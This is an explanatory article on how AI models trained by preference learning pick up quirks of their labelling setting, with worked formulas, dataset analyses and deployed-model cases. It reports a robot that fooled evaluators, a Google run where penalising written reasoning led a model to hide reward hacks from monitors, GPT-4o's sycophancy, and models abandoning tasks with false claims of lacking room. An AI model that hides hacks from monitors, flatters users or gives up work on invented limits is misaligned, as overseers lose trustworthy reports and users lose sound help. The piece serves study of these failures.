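# How AI models' learned preferences absorb quirks of the setting where they were taught

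## How a model is taught preferences, and where the setting gets in

Preference learning trains AI systems from comparisons. Developers who cannot write down a formula for good behaviour show a judge, either a person or another AI model, two samples of a system's behaviour and ask which is better. Training then makes the system more likely to behave in the ways the judge prefers. Chatbots usually go through this kind of training, and it strongly influences their tone, their caution and how they structure their answers. But judges work in a particular setting, with a particular screen, a particular pool of questions and answers, and a set amount of time for each comparison. A system can learn features of that setting instead of what its developers intended.

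The clearest case dates from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human choices between short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators saw only a flat picture of the scene, so the robot learned to win their approval by placing its hand between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

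*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) treats the hand as a case of partial observability. Whether a grasp is good depends on something the picture leaves out, so labels based on the picture cannot convey it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the technical paper from the project that produced the hand example, shows how many details of the labeling setup the researchers had to choose. Contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers dropped the usual penalty for large torques from the robot tasks because nobody can see torque in a video. For a pendulum-balancing task, the instructions ranked a visible, upright pendulum above one that had left the screen, so the labels also favored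 staying in the frame.

### From comparisons to a score

For language models, the basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the judge preferred. A reward model is trained on many such pairs to score any answer. The policy is the model that writes the answers and is trained to score well. When people provide the labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

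*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect labels showing which answer in each pair is preferred, and fit a reward model to those labels. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

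The link between labels and scores is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

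The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer scores from labellers' choices, and this is how the setting gets into the score. Suppose labellers see pairs that differ only in layout and pick the bulleted version 73% of the time. The best fit gives bullets a one-point bonus, whether the labellers find lists easier to use or the labelling tool happens to display lists neatly and run paragraphs together.

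The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. If both answers in every pair share a feature, the labels don't show whether that feature is preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward score as an absolute measurement, because the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt and scores far from the labelled data are extrapolations.

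In the final phase, training adjusts the policy to maximise its average score from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ. It keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model scores accurately.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the best policy π for a given reward satisfies

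r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and π_ref the starting model. The awkward term Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. What remains lets developers train the policy on preference pairs directly. A quirk in the labels then passes straight into the model that writes the answers, although the log-ratio still serves as an implicit score that researchers can compute and inspect.

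### The entry points

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents an open dataset of more than 40,000 preference pairs built at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Few datasets come with such a full account of how people made them, and this one shows most of the points where the setting can influence the preferences collected.

The first step is to collect prompts. The NVIDIA team drew its coding and non-English prompts from ShareGPT, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023, and the rest from WildChat, a larger and later collection. Labellers skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so a reward model trained on these pairs alone has to extrapolate when it scores answers to such requests. The format of prompts matters as much as their subject. If all the medical prompts came from multiple-choice exams, for example, labellers would prefer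 answers that open with the right letter, and the trained model could then answer a patient's worried question with just a letter.

A preference label can only compare the answers in the pool, so it matters which models wrote them. Wang and colleagues used 17 models whose licences allowed commercial use and paired answers from two different models each time. In such pairs, labels that favour a stronger model's answers also favour its verbal habits. If the better of two models opened every reply with "Certainly", a reward model could learn to score that word highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the pairs may teach coarse preferences about refusal or format and nothing subtle about truth. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, reports a working assumption among practitioners that answers should come from the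 model in training or a close relative, since different models write in different patterns.

Labels can also depend on the screen, the instructions and the time labellers are given. Lambert calls interface design more an art than a science, because researchers have hardly studied what small changes to it do. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs of answers, with the text blurred until the mouse passed over it. People often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly towards the end. Uncovering text with a mouse differs from ordinary reading, so the amounts may differ elsewhere, but an error in the last paragraph is plainly less likely to affect a label than one in the first.

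Time limits can be explicit. The legal evaluators in *JudgmentBench* (2026) had instructions to stop at 20 minutes per evaluation, even if a precise answer seemed to need longer, and some of the documents ran past 100 pages. They also could not record a tie. NVIDIA's labellers had no tie option either and were instructed to lean slightly towards the shorter answer when two seemed equal, which introduced a small preference for brevity. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists the number of points on a scale and the presence of a tie option among the choices that change the data.

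The company that employs the labellers may also influence their labels. In the NVIDIA data, labels from the vendor Scale AI cluster around a clear "better" for one side or the other, while those from a second vendor, Translated, cluster near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their staff differently, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier. The screen can influence labels too. In a hypothetical case, labellers use a tool that displays tables well, so they reward responses with tables. The model later puts tables into text messages, where they appear as rows of stray vertical bars.

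Metadata is anything visible alongside the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score display in all seven of their Atari games, since a network could have inferred the reward from it without learning anything about play. They also stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because the ending revealed part of the task. In a language-model project, the equivalent might be a green tick beside each answer that passed an automatic check. Labellers would come to trust the tick, and because it stayed in the training text, the reward model would learn to score answers by it.

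A reward can also apply in only one setting, such as a single product or persona. A company might reward very short answers in its smartwatch app and find that the model also gives very short answers on the desktop. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a verbal habit rewarded only under a "Nerdy" personality also appeared when that personality was not in use.

Limits on length and context also affect what a model learns. Wang and colleagues capped the preceding conversation at 2,000 words and had labellers skip prompts that called for answers longer than that. Casper and colleagues see a general trade-off: long conversations are expensive to label, so budgets keep them out of the data, and the trained model handles them less well. A cap can also teach the wrong preference more directly. If the software cuts every answer off at 400 words, thorough answers break off mid-sentence,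 labellers reject them, and the reward model learns that thoroughness is bad, though users will never face the cap.

### Artifact, learned bias, exploitation

People often use "bias" for faults in the labels, the reward model and the policy alike. Casper and colleagues separate these faults when they sort the problems of RLHF, and the robot hand shows why that helps. The labels contained an artifact, meaning a feature of the setting that predicts the label without being a reason for it. Labelers preferred clips in which the hand covered the object, whether or not the hand held anything. The reward model learned to score this overlap highly. Training then drove the policy to exploit that score, so the hand moved into the line of sight instead of to the object.

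An artifact can arise even when every label is correct. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a model's confident answers also tend to be its correct ones. Even if labellers always pick the correct answer, they will choose confident answers more often, and a reward model can learn to reward a confident tone.

One fault does not always lead to the next. A rare artifact may barely change the reward model's scores. A reward model may overrate answers in verse, but a policy that never writes verse during training is never rewarded for it. Some reward model errors also come from poor extrapolation to answers unlike any in the pairs, without any artifact. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) likewise separates faulty human feedback, with the hand as its example, from a reward model that generalises badly. The two faults need different repairs. The white lines worked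 because they changed what the judges could see, and they would not have helped a reward model that learned the wrong thing from good labels.

Some disagreement between labellers reflects real differences in values. Casper and colleagues found that three early RLHF projects reported agreement rates of only 63% to 77%, either among labellers or between labellers and researchers. Carelessness and the setting explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted contested pairs by hand and found that people disagreed about how to organise an answer, about matters of taste and about whether a refusal was right, and on refusals both sides may be sincere.

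Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the remedy depends on which of these is present. A measurement artifact calls for a better instrument or better screening of labellers, while a genuine difference in values calls for methods that represent more than one view. Common practice does not clearly separate the two. Wang and colleagues, for instance, dropped pairs on which labellers still disagreed strongly, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. This removes mistakes, but it also removes contested questions from the reward model's training data.

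Annotators' considered preferences are not always easy to separate from the effects of the setting. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task (including interface design) and the annotators, and notes that they interact. Layout is a hard case because a liking for bullet points could be a considered taste or a product of the tool. One way to check is to show the same answers in a different tool. If the preference changes with the display, the display was at least part of the cause.

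### What different kinds of evidence can show

Cases from deployed models show that models do absorb quirks of the setting in real training runs, at a scale where users notice. They are weak evidence about causes, because developers work out what happened afterwards and many things changed at once. Experiments on labellers give stronger evidence about causes, because a researcher can change the order of the answers, the screen or the time allowed while keeping the answers themselves the same. These experiments can prove that the setting affects human judgements, but not that any model learns the effect.

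Analyses of preference datasets measure how common a suspect feature is in the data developers use. These analyses find only correlations, and a longer answer may win because it is better, not because it is longer. To find out what a reward model has learned, researchers make counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single attribute, and compare the model's scores for them. Such pairs are hard to make because lengthening an answer, for example, usually changes what it says. Even when only one attribute changes, the comparison doesn't show where the bias came from.

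Only training experiments with a planted cue can trace the whole path from label to behaviour, because the experimenter put the cue there and knows what a model without it would do. But a planted cue may be stronger or tidier than anything in ordinary data. Experiments cannot settle when labels of a given kind fail to separate the intent from the setting, however many labels developers collect. Theory can address that question, but its answers hold only as far as its assumptions about judges and data do.

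## Cases from deployed models

Developers and users have described several models that picked up unintended habits. Four of these cases are detailed enough to examine, but the evidence for the cause is stronger in some than in others. It is strongest for a small Google training run, which can be compared with a similar run that lacked the fault. The next strongest case is the habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models, which the company traced to a single reward. In the third case, OpenAI knows which update made GPT-4o flatter its users, but not how much each change in that update contributed. The evidence is weakest for "context anxiety", a tendency to stop work early because of a supposed lack of space. Its origin in training is still a guess.

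### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to fix a program might detect the automatic tests and return the results needed to pass them without fixing the bug.

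In one Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts, or hacks, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up hacks or by no longer writing about them. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

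Google wanted the model to hack less, but the penalty depended partly on whether the model mentioned its hacks, and training changed the part of its behavior that the grader could see. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object came about in much the same way.

A second run makes the cause fairly firm. When Google hid the reasoning in a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, so a general drift in writing style is an unlikely explanation. The comparison covers only the mentions, though, so the 26% rise in signs of hacking could have come from ordinary training rather than the penalty. The figures also don't show that the model knew about the penalty, because training can suppress a phrase even in a model that doesn't know what its grader rewards. A different experiment is needed to detect reward-seeking, which is behaviour that changes with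 what the model believes its grader rewards.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so this case comes from a developer's training rather than a product. The size of the effect may also differ in other models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what their written reasoning contains. If that ability helps a model leave things out, the same penalty might have less effect on models with less control. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

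### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company began investigating the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

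The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in replies using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. This option instructed the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor who makes fun of pretension. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy reply mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average reply without that personality. If the mentions had come from an internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly.

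The instruction accounts for some of this, since a playful mentor might well bring up goblins. But mentions had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, checking whether those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored differently from those with neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned the creatures.

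This is good evidence that the reward favoured such answers, but weaker evidence that it favoured the words themselves, because an answer with a goblin in it may also have been livelier in other ways. Comparing the same answer with and without the goblin would be a cleaner test. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. That preference could have come from people's labels, another model's judgements or the description of the personality. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether a judge's screen or instructions shaped the reward.

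Because the reward applied only under the Nerdy instruction, OpenAI tracked mentions during training both with and without that instruction. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. The absolute numbers could still differ widely, since a rise from 10 to 30 mentions per thousand answers with the instruction and a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 without it would both be a tripling.

A language model gives each candidate word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising one word's score by δ multiplies its odds by e^δ, whatever the odds were before. A rare word's odds and probability are almost the same number, so raising its score equally under every instruction multiplies its frequency by nearly the same factor in each case. Training that made "goblin" more likely in general, rather than only under the Nerdy personality, should therefore produce this pattern of nearly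 equal relative growth. Another cause that acted on both conditions would produce the same pattern, and OpenAI calls the evidence only suggestive of transfer.

The model's habit of mentioning creatures could also spread through reused outputs. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained creatures, so the model came to mention them more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model that imitates a good answer also picks up its tics. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

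OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. This removed the instruction that had most strongly encouraged the habit, but did not retrain the model. For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Creature mentions rose again from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, where OpenAI added an instruction to curb it. The company also published a command that lets users remove that instruction.

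Only the changes to the reward and the training data address the source, and OpenAI's account from April 2026 includes no results from a model trained after those changes. The explanation is detailed and plausible, but OpenAI has not tested it by training a model in the same way without the Nerdy reward, the supposed cause. Such a model would have been the equivalent of Google's second run.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

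On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to say what would please the user. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes flattery as well as replies that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions or reinforced negative emotions.

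The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Unlike a labeller, who compares two replies, a user who presses one of these buttons judges a single reply to their own question, often on the spot. If the reply praises their plan to leave a job, they rate it long before they see the consequences of leaving. The ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI also acknowledges that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, and says this probably amplified the shift.

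OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted a few days earlier, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A button under a single reply is a good way to collect short-term feedback but a poor way to record how those interactions change.

The update that introduced the thumbs data also included other changes, such as some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI usually tests many such changes separately and then combines them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that the combined changes may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had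 no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a new reward can do this even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ · r_primary + w₂ · r_user

A flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the user signal. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the user signal 0.2, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Examining either signal separately would show no change.

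OpenAI's pre-launch checks partly shared the weakness of the new reward. The company gave the model to a small number of users and looked at aggregate measures that typically include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model, but they would be expected to if training had taught it to earn their approval, so the trial offered little protection against sycophancy. OpenAI's other behavioural tests also looked good, but none of those it required for deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

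OpenAI restored the earlier version and got more balanced behaviour, which is good reason to blame the update as a whole. However, the rollback does not show which change within the update was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the update that each left out one change, and neither of its posts reports such versions. The signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings plausibly contributed, but nobody outside the company can estimate how much.

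It is also debatable whether the ratings were wrong, since some users may really have enjoyed the flattery. But OpenAI wanted a model that would serve people well over time, so it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback.

### Context anxiety

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it found that the model was unusually attentive to this limit. Cognition listed how the model managed its context window among the "fascinating behaviors" it had discovered.

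*The model that learned to worry*, a blog post by fischerafael, retells how a model rushed, took shortcuts and wrapped up unfinished tasks as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window. It consistently underestimated how much room it had left, and its wrong estimates were oddly precise. Cognition's workaround involved switching on a trial version with a million-token window. People came to call the behaviour "context anxiety", though the nickname doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

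*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested for something similar under controlled conditions. The researchers gave six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers could vary the length of the task, from 7 moves to 4,095. Every solution fitted well within the models' limits. A panel of language models then checked the reasoning behind each attempt for claims that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity.

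Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up with such a claim in 73.4% of its failed attempts, DeepSeek R1 in 66.3% and Kimi K2 Thinking in 41.6%. The share was much lower for o4 Mini (19.7%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (10.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.1%). When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which inspired the nickname, seldom gave up this way, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 usually did. The experiment doesn't show whether the puzzle brings out a different habit from the one Cognition saw in long coding jobs or Cognition's software made the habit worse.

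Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained signs of worry, controlling for the model and the number of disks. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because an abandoned attempt cannot be correct. Correct answers with signs of worry were 54% longer than those without. When asked afterwards how many tokens the solution had required, the models overestimated by about 24% when they had shown worry and underestimated by 19% when they had not. Igbinedion and colleagues suspect that the overestimate comes first and leads the model to give up. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the models made their estimates only after they had finished.

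Further training reduced the habit. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct reasoning from which they had removed every example with signs of worry. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers. On five disks, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 0.28 to 0.12 and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. A second copy was trained on all the correct reasoning, including the worried examples, and its accuracy dropped to 46.7%. The percentages are consistent with 30 puzzles per level, which would make the rise two puzzles and the drop nine, so the drop is the more interesting result. Every example in the unfiltered set had led to a correct solution, yet training on it lowered accuracy, while training on the filtered set did not. OpenAI's reused goblin answers carried the same kind of risk, because answers good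 enough to imitate can still contain an unwanted habit.

None of this shows where the habit came from. On the day of Cognition's announcement, Kellogg (2025) guessed in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* that Anthropic had in effect trained Claude Code, its own coding tool, into the model. Sonnet 4.5 summarised aggressively near the end of its window and wrote its thoughts and observations into files, which Kellogg thought resembled how Claude Code handles long tasks. If the guess is right, the model learned habits suited to one product and kept them in another. But files and summaries are useful in almost any long task, so the resemblance is weak evidence. DeepSeek R1, from a different company, gave up on the puzzles far more readily than Sonnet 4.5 did.

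Another conjecture is that the habit carries over from training at shorter context lengths. Suppose a model is trained on tasks in software that ends the attempt when the context window is full. Unfinished attempts earn no reward, so the model does better if it wraps up early. Users may later give it a larger window, or run it in software that condenses the earlier work and lets it continue. The model may still hurry, even though it no longer needs to. This would be a clear case of a model learning a limit of its training setting as if it were part of the task.

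This explanation remains a conjecture. Another is that developers sometimes penalise long or costly answers, which could also teach a model to stop too soon. A habit learned from full context windows should appear mostly near the limit, whereas one learned from a length penalty could appear anywhere. In the puzzle experiment, models gave up more often as the puzzles grew harder, even though every solution would have fitted easily, which is at least as consistent with a length penalty. A proper test would be to train two otherwise similar models at different context lengths and compare how early they stop. Igbinedion and colleagues did not attempt this, and outsiders cannot do it with Anthropic's models.

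### What a company's own account leaves out

Retrospective accounts depend on when the company writes them. In its first post on GPT-4o, OpenAI gave one main cause, short-term feedback. In a second post a few days later, on 2 May, it described several changes that had each looked harmless but may have done damage together. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first post "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as a much deeper explanation, though it too was an early assessment.

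Outsiders also cannot repeat the investigation, because they lack the rewards, the training data and the intermediate versions of the model. They can check whether an explanation makes sense, but not whether a different one would fit the data better. Investigators who find a convincing cause may stop looking for others. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately, but less obvious rewards could have made smaller contributions.

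The larger gap is the cases that nobody noticed. The goblins were easy to catch because "goblin" is a rare and funny word that a computer can count. Even so, the first investigation included them only because one researcher had happened to see a few, and OpenAI did not find the cause until after it had launched GPT-5.4. If a reward made answers slightly more cautious, or moved the main point from the first paragraph to the second, there would be no such word to search for. It can also be hard to tell a quirk from a legitimate use, since someone had to work out that most mentions of frogs in OpenAI's data were legitimate.

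Developers can also discover a training fault without seeing any change in behaviour. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The fault resembles the one in Google's run, but OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. It could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. Some doubt therefore remains, even though OpenAI knew exactly what had gone wrong and looked for the consequences.

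The published cases cannot show how common the problem is, because companies choose which incidents to write about and nobody has counted the flawed rewards that had no noticeable effect. The accounts also contain little about the judges. Thumbs-up ratings, for example, record that a user approved of a complimentary reply, but not whether the same user would have approved of the same advice without the compliments. Finding out would require showing people both versions.

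## Experiments on the people who give the labels

People often contradict themselves when researchers ask them the same question twice or reword it, yet developers usually assume that a training label records a preference the labeller had. Random contradictions mostly add noise to what a reward model learns, but contradictions that shift many people's answers in the same direction can teach it a bias.

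### Four types of response

Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. In a 1964 study by Converse, which Ghafouri and colleagues cite, many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sort labellers' responses into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the labeller forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, as when a labeller misunderstands the task. A genuine preference reflects the labeller's values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled.

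A single label doesn't reveal its type, because a person who clicks "A" may care a great deal or not at all. The tests therefore compare several responses from the same person.

| Type of response | Test | Typical result | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Repeat the item later | Scores swing widely on content that gives little reason for any preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
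| Constructed preference | Reword the item but keep its meaning | The score changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Swap the order of the answers, or check the scores of answers that plainly failed | The choice follows the position, or a failed answer scores well | Repair the task or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | Run all these tests and compare related items | Responses stay stable and fit the person's other views | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

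These tests miss labellers who consistently answer a different question from the one the developers had in mind. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and all three could give stable answers for years. Researchers would have to interview them or compare how different groups respond to the same items to discover the difference.

### Repeated and reworded items

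Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted scores for similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (19.9%) met that threshold. But the answers were identical in only 65 of the 136, and a person may reasonably give different scores to different answers. Counting similar prompts more broadly raises the rate to about 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs count as similar. The strictest comparison leaves 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model.

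The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. A third person gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words.

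The examples are persuasive, but the classification partly follows from the researchers' assumptions. They judged that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so all 18 cases with generic content predictably came out as non-attitudes. They also classified only inconsistent cases, so the data don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

PluriHarms examined seven pairs of related prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and people's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average scores for these requests were 79.6 and 64.7. Two questions about security research had almost equal averages, 48.2 and 49.3, although 22.2% of the people who rated both changed their score by more than 30 points.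 These changes cancelled out in the averages, but the changes for the reactor requests didn't, so a model trained on the reactor scores could learn that some technical phrases are more dangerous than others.

To see how inconsistency affects group decisions, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated a ratio for each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of that person's scores

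A ratio near 1 means the scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection would. A low ratio means the person scores the theme more uniformly. People below the median ratio gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than those of people above it. When the researchers simulated panels of five people, filtering out the more inconsistent people flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

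The two groups' mean ratings differ by 13.2 points, but the paper's abstract describes this gap as a shift of over 13 points caused by filtering. If each group supplied half the scores, removing the less consistent group would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points. The flips are also hard to interpret. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came from the more consistent group and 11 when they came from the less consistent group. Panels from a random half of the labellers would probably flip some labels too. The result shows that a small panel's labels can easily change with its members, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are more accurate.

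Filtering could introduce its own distortion. Suppose one labeller scores five prompts about weapons 95, 100, 100, 100 and 95. Another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, because some ask about history and others ask for instructions. The variances are 6 and 800. If random sets of each person's scores have a variance of about 800, the ratio of the weapons variance to the random variance is below 0.01 for the first labeller and about 1 for the second. A filter would remove the second labeller, who may have read the prompts more carefully.

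Strict labellers' scores also have little room to vary because they are near the top of the scale, which could explain part of the strong negative correlation between a person's inconsistency and their harm scores (r = −0.65). A developer who filtered by this ratio might therefore end up with a more cautious model without removing any mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predict hardly any of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by recruiting people with particular traits.

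*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a simpler test with preference pairs. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases: 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better. That difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

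An agreement rate of 68% can reflect a clear preference. Ignoring ties, people who chose one answer 80% of the time and decided afresh on each occasion would agree at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One in five of their labels would still go against that preference.

### Changing the question

Developers can ask labellers to score each answer separately or to choose between two. If people had fixed preferences, the higher-scoring answer would also win the direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of judgement for 500 pairs of answers, with scores on a seven-point scale. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs.

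Most of the mismatches involved ties. In about 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the two formats produced opposite winners. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. Ordinary disagreement between labellers probably explains some of the opposite results, because a fourth labeller's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on just one side as half a match.

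The format evaluators used affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its direct choices. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model, then had people compare the results with those of a reference model. When the human evaluators chose directly between answers, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When the evaluators gave scores, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on scores. A team that trained and tested only with direct choices would therefore see a large advantage for that format that disappears when evaluators give scores.

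Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed the presentation more systematically. Participants learned a driving game in which they lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared short clips of the game. People can judge a clip by its partial return, which is the number of points earned in it, or by its regret, which measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available ones. A car that collects a coin while driving away from the goal may do well on partial return but badly on regret. Most RLHF methods assume that people judge by partial return.

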